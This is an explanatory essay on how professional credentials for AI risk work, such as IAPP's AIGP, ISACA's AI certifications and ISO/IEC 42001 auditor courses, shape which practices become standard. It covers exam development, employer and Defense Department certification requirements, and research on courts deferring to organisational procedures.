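# How professional credentialing shapes which AI risk practices become standard

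## What credentials are and who issues them for AI risk

A professional credential is formal recognition that a person or organisation has met a set requirement. Medicine and accounting have relied on credentials for generations, and information security for a few decades. Since 2024, several professional bodies and training companies have begun issuing them for AI risk. This work involves finding out what can go wrong with an AI system, deciding who is responsible for it, and checking that precautions are in place. People who hold these credentials write company policies on AI, audit how organisations use it, or manage the security of AI systems.

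The body that issues an AI risk credential usually decides what a certified specialist considers good practice, because it chooses what the exam covers and the specialist's course follows the exam. Employers often ask for a certificate because they cannot judge the specialist's methods themselves. Relying on the issuer's judgment does little harm in a settled field, but AI risk is not settled, and many of its practices are only a few years old.

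### Types of credential

Most AI risk credentials are voluntary certifications that a private or professional body awards to individuals, usually after an exam. ISACA, an association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, issues a well-known certification in information security, the Certified Information Security Manager (CISM). More than 100,000 people have earned it since 2002, according to ISACA's *CISM has been earned by more than 100,000 information security professionals*. An employer may require a CISM, but the law generally does not require one for managing a company's security.

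A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do certain work. In the United States, state boards of accountancy license Certified Public Accountants (CPAs), and state law allows only licence holders to sign audit opinions. None of the AI risk credentials described below is a licence.

A professional register is a list of practitioners whom a recognised body has assessed and can remove. The General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors in the UK, and a doctor who loses their place on it can no longer practise there. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes certification, which helps people build knowledge of a subject, from registration, which assesses their existing skills and experience against the standards of a profession. The roadmap's model from a neighbouring field is the UK Cyber Security Council, which wrote a common standard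 of competence for security workers so that employers could recognise a good one.

Organisations can also hold credentials, such as a management-system certification, which is a finding that an organisation's procedures meet a standard. Companies have long sought these certificates for information security under ISO/IEC 27001, and a counterpart for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since December 2023. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, it covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. An auditor who certifies a company to this standard examines how the company runs its AI work but does not test the AI system itself, so a certified company could still sell a model that gives dangerous advice.

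Accreditation is the approval of organisations that certify, test or audit others. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, assesses the medical laboratories that test patients' samples, and has now extended its remit to AI. To be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets up procedures that follow the standard, and a certification body audits the company. UKAS checks the certification body against two further standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, which set out how it must work and what its auditors must know. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certification bodies close to approval and twelve more in the queue. The British Standards Institution was the first to be approved. That November it announced its accreditation by UKAS and by the Dutch accreditor, calling this a world first (BSI, 2025). It added American accreditation in March 2026 (BSI, 2026).

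Certification of people has its own standard, ISO/IEC 17024, and accreditation came later here. In September 2025, the UK government surveyed the field of AI assurance (measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted). It found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications and that their quality was hard to establish. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited two personnel schemes of PECB, a company that trains and certifies people in management standards. PECB (2026) says it is the first body in the world to receive this accreditation.

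In PECB's announcement, a UKAS director, Leanie Du Toit, described accreditation as assurance that the schemes operate "competently, consistently and impartially". An exam can meet that description while testing people on a practice that nobody has shown to reduce harm. At each level of the chain, somebody checks that a written requirement has been met, but these checks don't establish whether the requirement itself does any good.

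### The AI risk credentials of late 2026

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) was the first large professional body to offer an exam in AI governance. It put its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) exam on sale on 2 April 2024 and held the first sitting two days later at its own privacy conference (IAPP, 2024). The exam has no prerequisites, according to *What Is AIGP*, a guide from Training Camp, a company that prepares candidates.

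ISACA instead built on credentials that its candidates already had. It launched Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in May 2025, Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) in August 2025, and Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) in April 2026 (ISACA, 2026). Several companies, including PECB, BSI and TRECCERT, sell courses for lead auditors, the people who head an audit against ISO/IEC 42001. The engineers' association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which certifies people in AI ethics and, separately, certifies AI products.

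| Credential | Issuer | Launch | Entry requirement | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | IAPP | April 2024 | None | Knowledge of AI governance |
| AAIA | ISACA | May 2025 | CISA (ISACA's IT audit certification), or a listed audit or accounting designation with an IT audit or advisory role | Auditing AI, and using AI in audits |
| AAISM | ISACA | August 2025 | CISM or CISSP (a security certification from the association ISC2) | Managing the security of AI in an organisation |
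| AAIR | ISACA | April 2026 | Experience in IT risk or advisory work, plus one of 25 listed certifications | Assessing and managing AI risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | PECB, BSI, TRECCERT and others | BSI's by 2024 | At PECB: five years' work, two of them in AI, and 300 hours of auditing | Auditing an organisation's AI procedures |
| CertifAIEd Professional | IEEE | By 2024 | One year's use of AI at work | Applying IEEE's AI ethics framework |

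Certified auditors vary widely in experience, so a buyer who sees only "ISO/IEC 42001 auditor" on a CV learns little about the holder. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* describes a five-day course with an exam on the last day. All candidates sit the same exam, but their title depends on their experience. Someone with none becomes a Provisional Auditor, while someone with ten years' work and 1,000 hours of auditing becomes a Senior Lead Auditor. Other issuers set different requirements. TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* sets a pass mark of 60% and requires five years' work for the full title, while BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Practitioner* (2024) describes three successive grades.

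The credentials also differ in upkeep. IEEE's professional certificate requires a course and an exam and is valid for three years. ISACA requires AAIA holders to take ten hours of AI education a year and keep their underlying audit credential active (*How to get AAIA certified*).

ISACA's entry rules affect who decides what counts as good practice with AI. Candidates for the AAISM must already have passed an exam in general security management, and ISACA says the new credential builds on the best practices in those earlier exams. So some of what counts as good practice with AI comes from security and audit, where people settled it before current AI systems existed. This may be reasonable, since access control and record-keeping matter for AI too. The range of eligible professions has also grown. ISACA opened the AAIA to holders of three designations at launch, and its list now includes accountants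 from Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Hong Kong and Nigeria.

How many people hold these credentials is mostly unknown, so there is little evidence for any claim about how far they have spread through the workforce. IEEE is the exception. It publishes a registry of its certified professionals by name, which has just under 200 entries, including a few duplicates. IAPP has passed 100,000 certifications across all its programmes, most of which concern privacy, but White's *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* gives no separate figure for the AIGP. The 4,000 people IAPP mentioned at the launch had signed up for training, and some of them may never have sat the exam. ISACA's launch announcements for its three AI credentials, the newest of which is only months old, contain no holder numbers, and PECB gives none for its lead auditors.

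EXIN, a Dutch certification institute, launched an AI security certification in September 2026 (EXIN, 2026). ISACA is testing an AI governance certification for early 2027. In *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026), its strategy chief describes the certification as "an umbrella" over the work of security, audit and risk staff. ISC2 also plans an AI security exam for early 2027. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2 drew on surveys of 10,000 volunteers about their jobs and sought 3,000 people to sit a trial version in December. Candidates will need four years' experience, though ISC2 will waive this for anyone who already holds its CISSP or one of five other security credentials. There are also private standards for organisations, such as AIUC-1, which covers AI agents.

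### From an exam to standard practice

A practice that starts on a credentialing exam can spread far beyond it. For example, an issuer might test candidates on impact assessments, which are written estimates of whom an AI system might harm that a team completes before putting the system to use.

1. **Selection.** The issuer puts impact assessments into its body of knowledge, the published list of what a certified person should know and be able to do. It then settles the exam blueprint, which gives each part of that list a number or share of the questions.
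2. **Teaching.** Trainers build courses around the exam, and candidates learn one way of doing an assessment. The reach can be large: PECB alone works through more than 2,600 partner organisations and 2,100 trainers.
3. **Demand.** Employers ask for the credential in job advertisements, and buyers ask suppliers whether their staff hold it. The US Department of Defense, for instance, has approved the CISM for its programme of cyber workforce qualifications.
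4. **Audits and law.** Auditors begin to look for the assessment, and contracts, regulations or court rulings mention it. By now it is standard practice, one that practitioners must either follow or justify leaving out.
5. **Revision or retention.** New evidence arrives about whether such assessments prevent harm. The issuer changes the exam, or leaves it as it was.

Few practices will follow these steps exactly. Sometimes the law comes first. IEEE's course, for example, already teaches the European Union's AI Act, which the exam writers had no part in choosing. Teaching can also come before the exam, as it did at IAPP, which opened its AIGP training in 2023. A practice can also stop at any step, and many exam topics never reach a contract.

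How much the earlier steps matter depends on the last one. If issuers drop practices that fail, a poor choice at the first step wastes a few years of effort. If they do not, or if contracts and regulations still require a practice after the exam has dropped it, the waste keeps growing. IAPP seems to have anticipated some of this. When it released the first AIGP body of knowledge, its certification director expected updates and promised a review every six months. But a review may not lead to a revision, and changing the exam does not by itself change what earlier holders do at work.

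### Two expectations

People who favour AI credentials expect them to spread competence. IAPP's president, Trevor Hughes, argued at the launch of the training that the world needs "tens of thousands of professionals" to govern AI, with a common body of knowledge and a shared language. Ashley Casovan, who leads IAPP's AI governance work, said in the exam announcement that certifications help "to establish a common level of competencies". IAPP sells the exam and so has an interest in the claim, but others also report a shortage of skills. British assurance firms told the UK government that they struggle to find staff with the full range of skills. In a 2025 ISACA poll of over 3,000 professionals, which Maundrill cites, 32% said their organisation gave no employee any AI training. Even a modest exam could therefore help, if it makes people learn things they would otherwise have learned badly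 or not at all.

The opposite worry is that credentials will lock in immature practices. In 2025 the UK government held back from certifying assurance processes such as bias audits, because best practice was still emerging and certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Its roadmap also called certification "a static process", which makes it harder for firms to update their services as knowledge improves. It cited a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm.

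That warning was about processes, not people. For people, the same government preferred to go ahead gradually, through a consortium that would lay the groundwork for a profession. But the worry applies to people more than this distinction suggests, because an exam question needs a correct answer, and someone has to supply one even where specialists disagree. Much is still open to disagreement. In September 2026, more than two years after IAPP began to certify AI governance professionals, Casovan was still working out who such a professional is in *AI Governance Skills Framework*. She sorted the work into eight types, from legal to technical, and wrote that "the rules of play are still in flux".

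The two expectations could both come true, because the same exam might raise the ordinary standard of work and keep a mistaken practice in use. Evidence for the first would have to show that credential holders do better work than similar people without the credential, not just that they pass a test or earn more. Evidence for the second would have to show that a practice stayed in exams, contracts or audits well after good evidence had accumulated against it. AI credentials are too new to provide much evidence of either, since the AIGP exam is less than three years old. Credentials in information security, accounting and engineering have existed long enough to provide both.

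## How exam writers decide which practices to test

An AI risk practice reaches an exam when a fairly small group agrees that certified specialists should know it. Most issuers follow a similar procedure, which starts with a study of what people in the job do and ends with setting a pass mark.

### From a survey to a pass mark

Exam writers start with a job-practice analysis, a study of the tasks that make up a job and the knowledge and skills each task requires. *Certification Scheme* (2017), a set of training slides from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), describes the usual order. A panel of practitioners lists the tasks and drafts an outline of the exam's content, and then more practitioners are surveyed to check the outline. The panel should include a range of people. The slides describe a planned panel of 17 for analyzing the job of accreditation assessor, with a mix of regions,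 ages and experience.

Surveys of this sort usually ask how often people do a task and how important they think it is. If most AI governance staff say that they write impact assessments every month and consider them important, the task will go into the outline. A newer method that only a few of them have tried will score badly, even if it prevents more harm. This matters less in an older trade such as welding, where people have learned from past failures which joints crack. Many people in AI governance have not yet seen how well their precautions work.

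The outline becomes the body of knowledge, and the issuer then draws up the blueprint. The blueprint divides the questions among topics and sets which types of question to use. IAF's list also includes references, the published works that writers can cite to support an answer. A practice that nobody has yet written up in a form others accept is hard to include at this stage.

Then people write the questions. When the AIGP launched, IAPP (2024) told candidates that each question had one correct or best answer and three plausible wrong ones, and that about 30% of questions belonged to case studies. Of the exam's 100 questions, 85 count towards the score. Issuers commonly use unscored questions to try out new material. They rewrite or drop questions with poor statistics, such as those on which strong candidates do no better than weak ones.

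The last step is setting the pass mark. According to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, a board of experts does this for the AIGP after a trial period and statistical analysis. The board considers the exam as a whole and question by question, then decides how many correct answers a candidate should need. IAPP converts that number to 300 on a scale from 100 to 500, so a score of 300 does not mean that the candidate got 60% of the answers right. A pass means that, in the board's opinion, the candidate knows enough of the outline.

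Other organisations work similarly. ISACA recruited volunteers to take its AI risk exam, the AAIR, at a discount and give feedback before it finalised the certification. The NCCA, an American accreditor of certification programmes, arranges its standards in nearly the same order, from choosing the panel to setting the pass mark (NCCA, 2016).

### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

ISO/IEC 17024 makes most of this procedure compulsory for any body that wants accreditation to certify people. A new edition, the first since 2012, came out in March 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) from ANAB, the accreditation board of the American National Standards Institute. The transition policy of IAS (2026), another accreditor, gives certification bodies until March 2029 to adopt it. The main additions concern the use of AI in running exams. The core concepts in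 the rules for choosing content are unchanged but more explicit, according to *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026).

Those rules appear in full in the draft of the new edition, ISO (2025). A certification body must involve subject-matter experts and give a fair voice to the groups with a stake in the credential, "without any interest predominating". It must also carry out a job or practice analysis and keep it up to date. The analysis must identify the tasks that successful performance depends on and the competence each one needs, and confirm that the exam's content matches them.

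The draft standard's definitions limit what accreditation can establish. Although ISO (2026) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", it defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what the certification scheme intends it to measure. An exam on impact assessments is therefore valid if it distinguishes people who can carry them out from people who cannot, even if impact assessments prevent no harm.

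The draft is stricter about training. It treats an organisation that both teaches and certifies as a threat to impartiality, and requires it to keep the two activities separate. IAPP does this by barring its training staff from seeing the exam. This keeps the questions secret, but the course and the exam still follow the same body of knowledge, so a doubtful practice in that document would appear in both.

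The AIGP is not accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, but IAPP's general candidate handbook states that it follows the same policies and procedures as IAPP's accredited exams (IAPP, 2025). In mid-2026, IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* still listed only four credentials, all in privacy. IAPP explained that its Canadian and Asian privacy credentials were not on the list because they were too small to have the test data they would need, but it did not give this explanation for the AIGP.

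Nobody outside IAPP has confirmed, through accreditation, that the AIGP's practice analysis and pass mark meet the standard. This does not mean that the exam is poor, but IAPP's own *Understanding and Assessing Professional Credentials and Training* advises people comparing credentials to ask whether each has independent accreditation.

### Who chose the content of the AIGP

According to IAPP's general handbook, an exam development board writes each body of knowledge by turning the results of large surveys of qualified professionals into a list of topics. That method was hard to apply to AI governance in 2023 because few people yet worked as AI governance professionals. IAPP turned to volunteers from privacy, law, ethics, academia and computer science. So many came forward that IAPP developed its first AI governance body of knowledge "much more quickly than we normally would", in the words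 of its certification director, Doug Forman. IBM staff commented on drafts.

According to IAPP's *Exam Development Advisory Boards*, board members now write and approve questions, review the body of knowledge, approve the blueprint and pass mark, and comment on the questions in the practice survey. Applicants must already hold the credential their board oversees, so the people who revise the AIGP exam have already given enough of its expected answers to pass.

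IAPP's *AIGP Exam Development Board* lists 25 members, 15 of whom also hold at least one of IAPP's privacy credentials. The members' employers include Mastercard, Merck, Lockheed Martin and a large law firm. One member works at Google, the only listed employer that develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). A board like this knows how large companies buy and use AI. It probably has less direct experience of what goes wrong when a developer trains a frontier model, and that may affect which topics it considers central.

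It is harder to tell whether such a board would satisfy the rule against a predominating interest. The draft standard includes regulators, consumers and non-governmental organisations among the groups that may have a stake, and the AIGP list has few obvious representatives of these groups. But IAPP picks the boards of its privacy exams by the same criteria, and ANAB has accredited four of those exams.

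### What the AIGP covers

IAPP divides the AIGP's body of knowledge into four domains and each domain into competencies. Each competency has performance indicators, which are the tasks and abilities that questions can test. The exam blueprint gives a minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain and competency. The figures below come from IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), version 2.0.1, which took effect in February 2025.

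| Domain, version 2.0.1 | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Governing AI development | 21 | 25 | 23 |
| Governing AI deployment and use | 21 | 25 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 93 | 85 |

Version 2.1, in use since February 2026, keeps the four domains, and their midpoints again add up to 85, the number of scored questions. Named standards take up little of the exam. In version 2.1 they receive three to five questions, or roughly 4% to 6% of the score, compared with four to six questions in the year before. Those few questions have to cover five documents:

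- the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI
- the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute
- ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms
- ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard
- ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessments

Only a small share of the AIGP exam is tied to particular standards, which is a reason to worry less that the exam will fix one of them in place. Most of it covers tasks that aren't specific to any one standard, such as assigning responsibilities, keeping documents, checking supplier contracts and monitoring a system after release.

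The exam covers these tasks unevenly. Impact assessments have two indicators in version 2.0.1, one for organisations that develop AI and one for those that deploy it. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, appears once in version 2.1, as an example inside one indicator. The same was true a year earlier, when "misalignment with objectives" was listed in brackets with bias and complexity. That competency had four indicators and only four to six questions, so a candidate might well have taken the exam without being asked about misalignment.

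Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, appears only in lists of periodic activities. In version 2.0.1, these lists also include audits, threat modelling and security testing. They appear in two competencies, which have 13 indicators and a combined midpoint of 19 questions. If IAPP spread the questions evenly, the two indicators that mention red teaming would get about three questions, shared with the other listed activities. Candidates should therefore know that organisations carry out red teaming, but the outline does not require candidates to tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one.

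Question counts understate an outline's influence, though. Trainers usually teach everything in it because any of it could come up. Forman said in 2023 that IAPP expects "a degree of familiarity" with everything in the body of knowledge. Some safety measures also have their own indicator. For example, version 2.0.1 includes one on candidates' ability to set up a policy and controls for deactivating a model when necessary.

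### What IAPP removed

In version 2.1, IAPP says that it distils frameworks to their "most widely accepted elements". The previous version said that many frameworks had appeared in the past year, and that IAPP chose those that the world had accepted or that served as a foundation for newer ones. Both rules select for agreement. In a mature field, widely accepted practices are often effective, because people tend to abandon methods that keep failing, but nobody can yet assume this about AI governance.

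The revision of February 2025 put the rule into effect. IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* lists four kinds of material that the exam lost:

- the history of AI
- content that IAPP judged too technical and unconnected with governance
- laws and frameworks that were still emerging and that nobody had yet approved or adopted
- the whole of Domain VII, "Contemplating ongoing issues and concerns"

IAPP said it wanted the exam to focus on the practical responsibilities that governance staff face every day rather than on theoretical questions. That is a sensible aim for a job exam, but in AI risk, practical decisions often depend on unresolved questions. For example, someone who must decide whether a system is ready for release needs some idea of how far specialists trust the available tests. IAPP has not fully updated its promotional material to reflect the change. It still promises "knowledge of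 debated issues surrounding AI governance" on its web page for the credential, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, which also lists what is new in the 2026 exam.

In 2025 IAPP added an indicator that fitted the rule poorly. It required candidates to understand the "methodologies, tools, metrics and measurements on AI safety" of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme NIST had launched only the year before to work out how to test AI systems in conditions close to real use. Four indicators shared four to six questions, so this one accounted for about one question. A year later IAPP dropped ARIA from version 2.1. Its list of changes for 2026 mentions newly passed laws, wider use of the word "system" and some extra examples, but not ARIA.

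IAPP added ARIA when the programme was very new and dropped it within a year, which counts against the strongest version of the lock-in worry. The choice of what to drop is less reassuring, because ARIA was the only named standard or tool that dealt mainly with measuring what AI systems do. The others, in both versions, consist of principles, definitions and organisational procedures. Without IAPP's reasons, it is impossible to say whether the board found ARIA unhelpful, too unfinished to test, or too small to keep.

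### Fitting AI into the existing risk register

ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* describes 90 questions in three domains. Running a risk programme accounts for 42% of the exam (about 38 questions), governance and frameworks for 37% (about 33), and the life cycle of AI systems for 21% (about 19). The life cycle domain, the smallest, covers how people design, train, test and retire AI systems.

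ISACA also lists 23 tasks. At least eight of them involve fitting AI into something an organisation already has: its enterprise risk framework, governance programmes, awareness training, risk reports, incident management, change management, continuity plans, and "existing risk register and control taxonomies". A risk register is a list of known risks, usually with an owner and an estimated likelihood and severity for each. A control taxonomy sorts precautions into standard types.

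Unlike the AIGP, the AAIR outline names no standard, so ISACA could replace one framework with another without changing the outline. The outline does specify a method, which ISACA's strategy chief, Chris Dimitriadis, defended when the credential launched. "The tools to manage AI risk already exist," he told SecurityBrief US, referring to risk management, prevention, detection, incident response and recovery.

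For many AI risks he is probably right. A chatbot's leak of customer records belongs in the same register as any other leak, and the people who handle it will work faster if they already know the form. The method suits other risks less well, because a register entry needs a rough likelihood and nobody can reliably estimate how likely a model is to behave well in tests and badly in use. Someone still has to enter a figure, and a manager may later give it more weight than it deserves. ISACA seems to accept that older skills are not enough. Its *Who AAIR is for and when it's the right credential* argues that general risk roles cannot absorb AI oversight indefinitely "without specialist depth". The task list also includes watching for emerging AI risks and assessing human oversight at critical decision points.

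### Whether multiple choice favours settled practices

All AIGP questions are multiple choice, which plausibly pushes the exam towards settled practices with familiar names. The issuer must be able to defend the correct answer to a candidate who complains. If specialists disagree about a question, strong candidates will split between the options, and the question will look flawed in the exam statistics. A question about which systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk is easier to defend than one about how much red teaming is enough before a release, because only the first has a published answer.

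IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) includes an example question on the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment. The right answer is to understand a system's potential benefits and harms, and the wrong ones concern return on investment, computing power and design components. A candidate can answer correctly without knowing how often impact assessments miss the harms they are meant to find. According to the 2025 body of knowledge, IAPP's questions mostly test remembering, understanding, applying and analysing, which rank below evaluation, including judging and critiquing, on the scale IAPP uses.

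Exam writers can still use this format to test unsettled subjects. They could describe a company that relies on a single bias test and ask which conclusion the result supports. They could also ask what researchers have and have not shown about impact assessments, and a defensible answer might be "Few studies have measured whether they reduce harm." Case studies allow this kind of reasoning, and the newer questions with three correct options out of five allow for more than one good practice.

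The AIGP's history also suggests that the multiple-choice format does not by itself determine which topics are tested. The first exam was entirely multiple choice, yet IAPP's handbook instructed candidates to become proficient in all seven domains, including the one on ongoing issues. IAPP then dropped that domain and kept the format. It attributed the decision to its focus on practical work, though difficulty in writing good questions may also have contributed. The format makes settled topics easier to test, but the rule of choosing widely accepted elements seems to exclude more topics than the format does. Outsiders cannot settle this by reading the exam, because candidates must sign an agreement to keep its questions confidential.

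Accredited exams can use formats other than multiple choice. The draft of ISO/IEC 17024 allows written, oral, practical and observational exams, so an examiner could hand a candidate a flawed red-team report and ask what is missing. But the draft also requires issuers to show that results are comparable from one exam to the next, which is much easier with fixed answers than with examiners' judgement. An issuer that tests thousands of people around the world has good practical reasons to choose fixed answers.

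### The case for leaving drafts out

Exam writers who exclude unfinished rules also protect candidates from studying material that may never take effect. Canada's Bill C-27, for example, combined privacy reform with a law on AI. An unofficial *AIGP Study Guide* (2024) directed candidates to an article about it. The bill never passed, so anyone who memorised its details for an exam in 2024 learned rules that never applied. In its *Data Privacy Frontline Report* (2026), Privacy Analytics expected the Canadian government to reintroduce privacy legislation after earlier efforts had stalled.

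IAPP gave a related reason for leaving out US state AI laws in 2025. It said these laws were piecemeal and could easily overwhelm the rest of the exam, and it trusted people to study the ones that applied to their own employer. The exclusion of emerging law was temporary. For the 2026 exam, IAPP widened the competency on the EU's AI Act to include other AI laws that had passed in the meantime.

The defence works well for laws because a law binds people from a definite date, whether or not it is a good one, so an exam writer loses little by waiting for that date. A risk practice has no such date, and the nearest equivalent is publication as a formal standard. In version 2.1, for example, IAPP added ISO/IEC 42005, which was published in 2025, and dropped ARIA. The standard's publication showed that a committee had agreed on how to carry out an impact assessment. The exam board would need a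 different kind of evidence to learn whether assessments done that way prevent harm, and neither IAPP's selection rule nor ISO/IEC 17024 requires the board to look for it.

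## How employers, buyers and the law make tested practices expected

A company doesn't have to do what its staff learned to get certified. It can employ ten AIGP holders and never carry out an impact assessment, and it will have no trouble until a customer, a regulator or a judge asks why. Whether they ask depends partly on what other companies do. Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied how practices spread this way, mostly in personnel management. The US military is an example of what happens when a very large employer writes certificates into its rules.

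### Why organisations in a field grow alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations become more similar even while each is trying to change, and described three pressures that cause this.

Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government that regulates it or a major customer. An insurer that ties its cover to a private standard like AIUC-1 also applies this pressure. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. For example, a bank that does not know how to oversee a chatbot will look at what a bigger bank did. Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who took the same courses and belong to the same associations carry the same idea of proper work from one employer to the next.

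Credentials mainly add to the normative pressure. Someone who studied impact assessments for an exam will probably propose them at work, and the colleague who reviews the proposal may have taken the same exam. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations would resemble one another more if they relied heavily on academic credentials when choosing staff. The same reasoning applies to professional certificates, even though they aren't degrees. They also predicted that organisations would copy one another more when it is uncertain which methods achieve their goals, which describes AI risk work well.

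DiMaggio and Powell argued that all three pressures can operate without any evidence that a practice makes an organisation work better. If they are right, a practice's popularity is weak evidence that it works, especially in a field where few people have measured results. Practices that spread this way can still be good. Hospitals became more alike as they adopted handwashing, for example, and patients benefited.

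### When the Pentagon required certificates

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, is the clearest case of an employer tying jobs to professional exams. It issued Directive 8570 in 2004 and a detailed manual in December 2005. The manual sorted security posts into categories and levels and listed commercial certifications that could qualify someone for each. A technician at the second level, for example, could qualify with Security+, an entry-level exam from the trade association CompTIA.

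The department extended the rule to its suppliers through a contract clause dated January 2008. Contractors' staff without a current certification could not access the department's systems for security work, so suppliers needed certified staff for that work even if their managers thought the certificates worthless.

Directive 8570 also gave issuers that hoped to be on the department's list a strong reason to seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, because the department wanted accredited certifications. In 2011 CompTIA stopped awarding Security+ for life and began to require renewal every three years, in line with that standard. It is hard to say how much of the growth in security certification came from the directive, because private demand for security staff was rising at the same time. A buyer of this size could plainly influence how issuers ran their exams, but it had much less influence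 over the content, since it accepted exams that issuers had already designed for a wider market.

In 2023 the Department of Defense replaced its 2005 manual with *DoDM 8140.03*, which relies less on exams. According to *US Department of Defense 8140 Mandate*, a guide from SANS, which sells security training, people can now meet the basic requirement through a certification, a training course or formal education. They must also show that they can do the job in their own workplace, which the guide calls "always required". To stay qualified, they keep their certification current or complete 20 hours of learning a year. The appendices to the *8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025) show that by December 2025 the department was also circulating guidance on counting experience.

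The new system attaches requirements to positions. Each position has a three-digit code for its work role and a level of basic, intermediate or advanced. The department has published no table for converting the old categories into the new ones, according to Jones's *IAT, IAM, IASAE and the DCWF Role Codes*, a guide for people seeking jobs that need a security clearance. The old vocabulary still survived. The contract clause had brought the phrase "IAT Level II", the 2005 manual's name for the second technical level, into a generation of job descriptions. The department cancelled the manual on 15 February 2023, but contracting officers did not begin working from a text that omits the clause until 1 February 2026. For nearly three years, suppliers therefore faced a contract term that referred to a cancelled manual. The clause is still printed in the codified regulations.

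The deadlines have also been long. The Department of Defense's *DoD 8140 Implementation Timelines* gave cybersecurity staff until February 2025, two years after the manual came out, to meet the basic requirement. Staff in four other groups, including general IT and intelligence, had until February 2026, and their workplace qualification is due a year later. SANS has since reported a memo that gives all parts of the department and its cyberspace contractors 18 months to comply fully.

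The department's work roles include "AI adoption specialist" and "AI innovation leader," according to QuickStart, another training company. But the five groups in the timeline do not include the one for data and AI, and QuickStart notes that some entries in the department's table of accepted qualifications are still blank. It is unclear whether any of the AI risk credentials is approved for these roles. The department could add one without a new directive, because it revises the table from time to time and published version 2.1 in late 2025.

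Employers outside the military have no such rule for AI governance staff. Requiring the AIGP would also rule out many capable people who have not taken such a new exam. Employers can avoid this by listing it as "preferred". Counts of job advertisements should therefore separate required credentials from preferred ones, because counting every mention would exaggerate how often employers require the credential.

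### How courts come to accept what professionals recommend

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that when a profession settles on a useless practice, courts often reinforce it. Her theory, legal endogeneity, holds that organisations help create the meaning of the laws that are supposed to govern them.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify what procedures employers should adopt. Personnel specialists guessed at what would comply and recommended measures such as written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. Employers adopted them, partly to show that they took the law seriously. As these measures became common, lawyers cited them in court as signs of good faith. Judges, many of whom had led or represented large organisations, came to agree and to treat the measures as evidence of compliance.

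Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, traced how employers' complaint procedures gained legal weight. They compared the advice in personnel journals, the dates when employers in a national survey created such procedures, and the way federal courts treated them. The personnel profession promoted the procedures as protection against lawsuits before court rulings gave much support for that claim. Courts later began to give the procedures weight because so many employers had adopted them, which made the profession's advice more accurate.

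Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) ran a larger test in *When organizations rule*. They took a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, choosing every fiftieth case from a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 types of procedure, policy and office. The main measure was deference. A judge deferred by treating the existence of a procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the procedure was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not.

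In a 1984 case, a hospital employee claimed he had lost his job because of his race. The appeals court held it against him that he had not used the hospital's complaint procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court also accepted that the hospital was reducing its workforce, although he was the only person dismissed. In a 2000 New York case, a company's harassment policy told employees to report first to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

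Other judges examined employers' procedures more closely. In 1986 a power company refused to promote a woman and cited its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and the woman won. The researchers did not count cases like this as deference. They also excluded cases in which a judge analyzed a procedure even briefly and found it adequate, so their definition was fairly narrow.

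*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to show how deference grew. In district courts, where cases begin, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it appeared in no opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. With the court, the year, the type of claim and the kind of employee held constant, each procedure that a judge deferred to cut the odds of such a win by about two-thirds. An employee who otherwise had a 43% chance would have had about a 20% chance if the judge deferred to one procedure, and about 19% if the judge instead examined it and found it adequate. An unexamined procedure therefore helped the employer nearly as much as one that had passed inspection, and judges deferred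 to almost twice as many procedures as they examined and approved.

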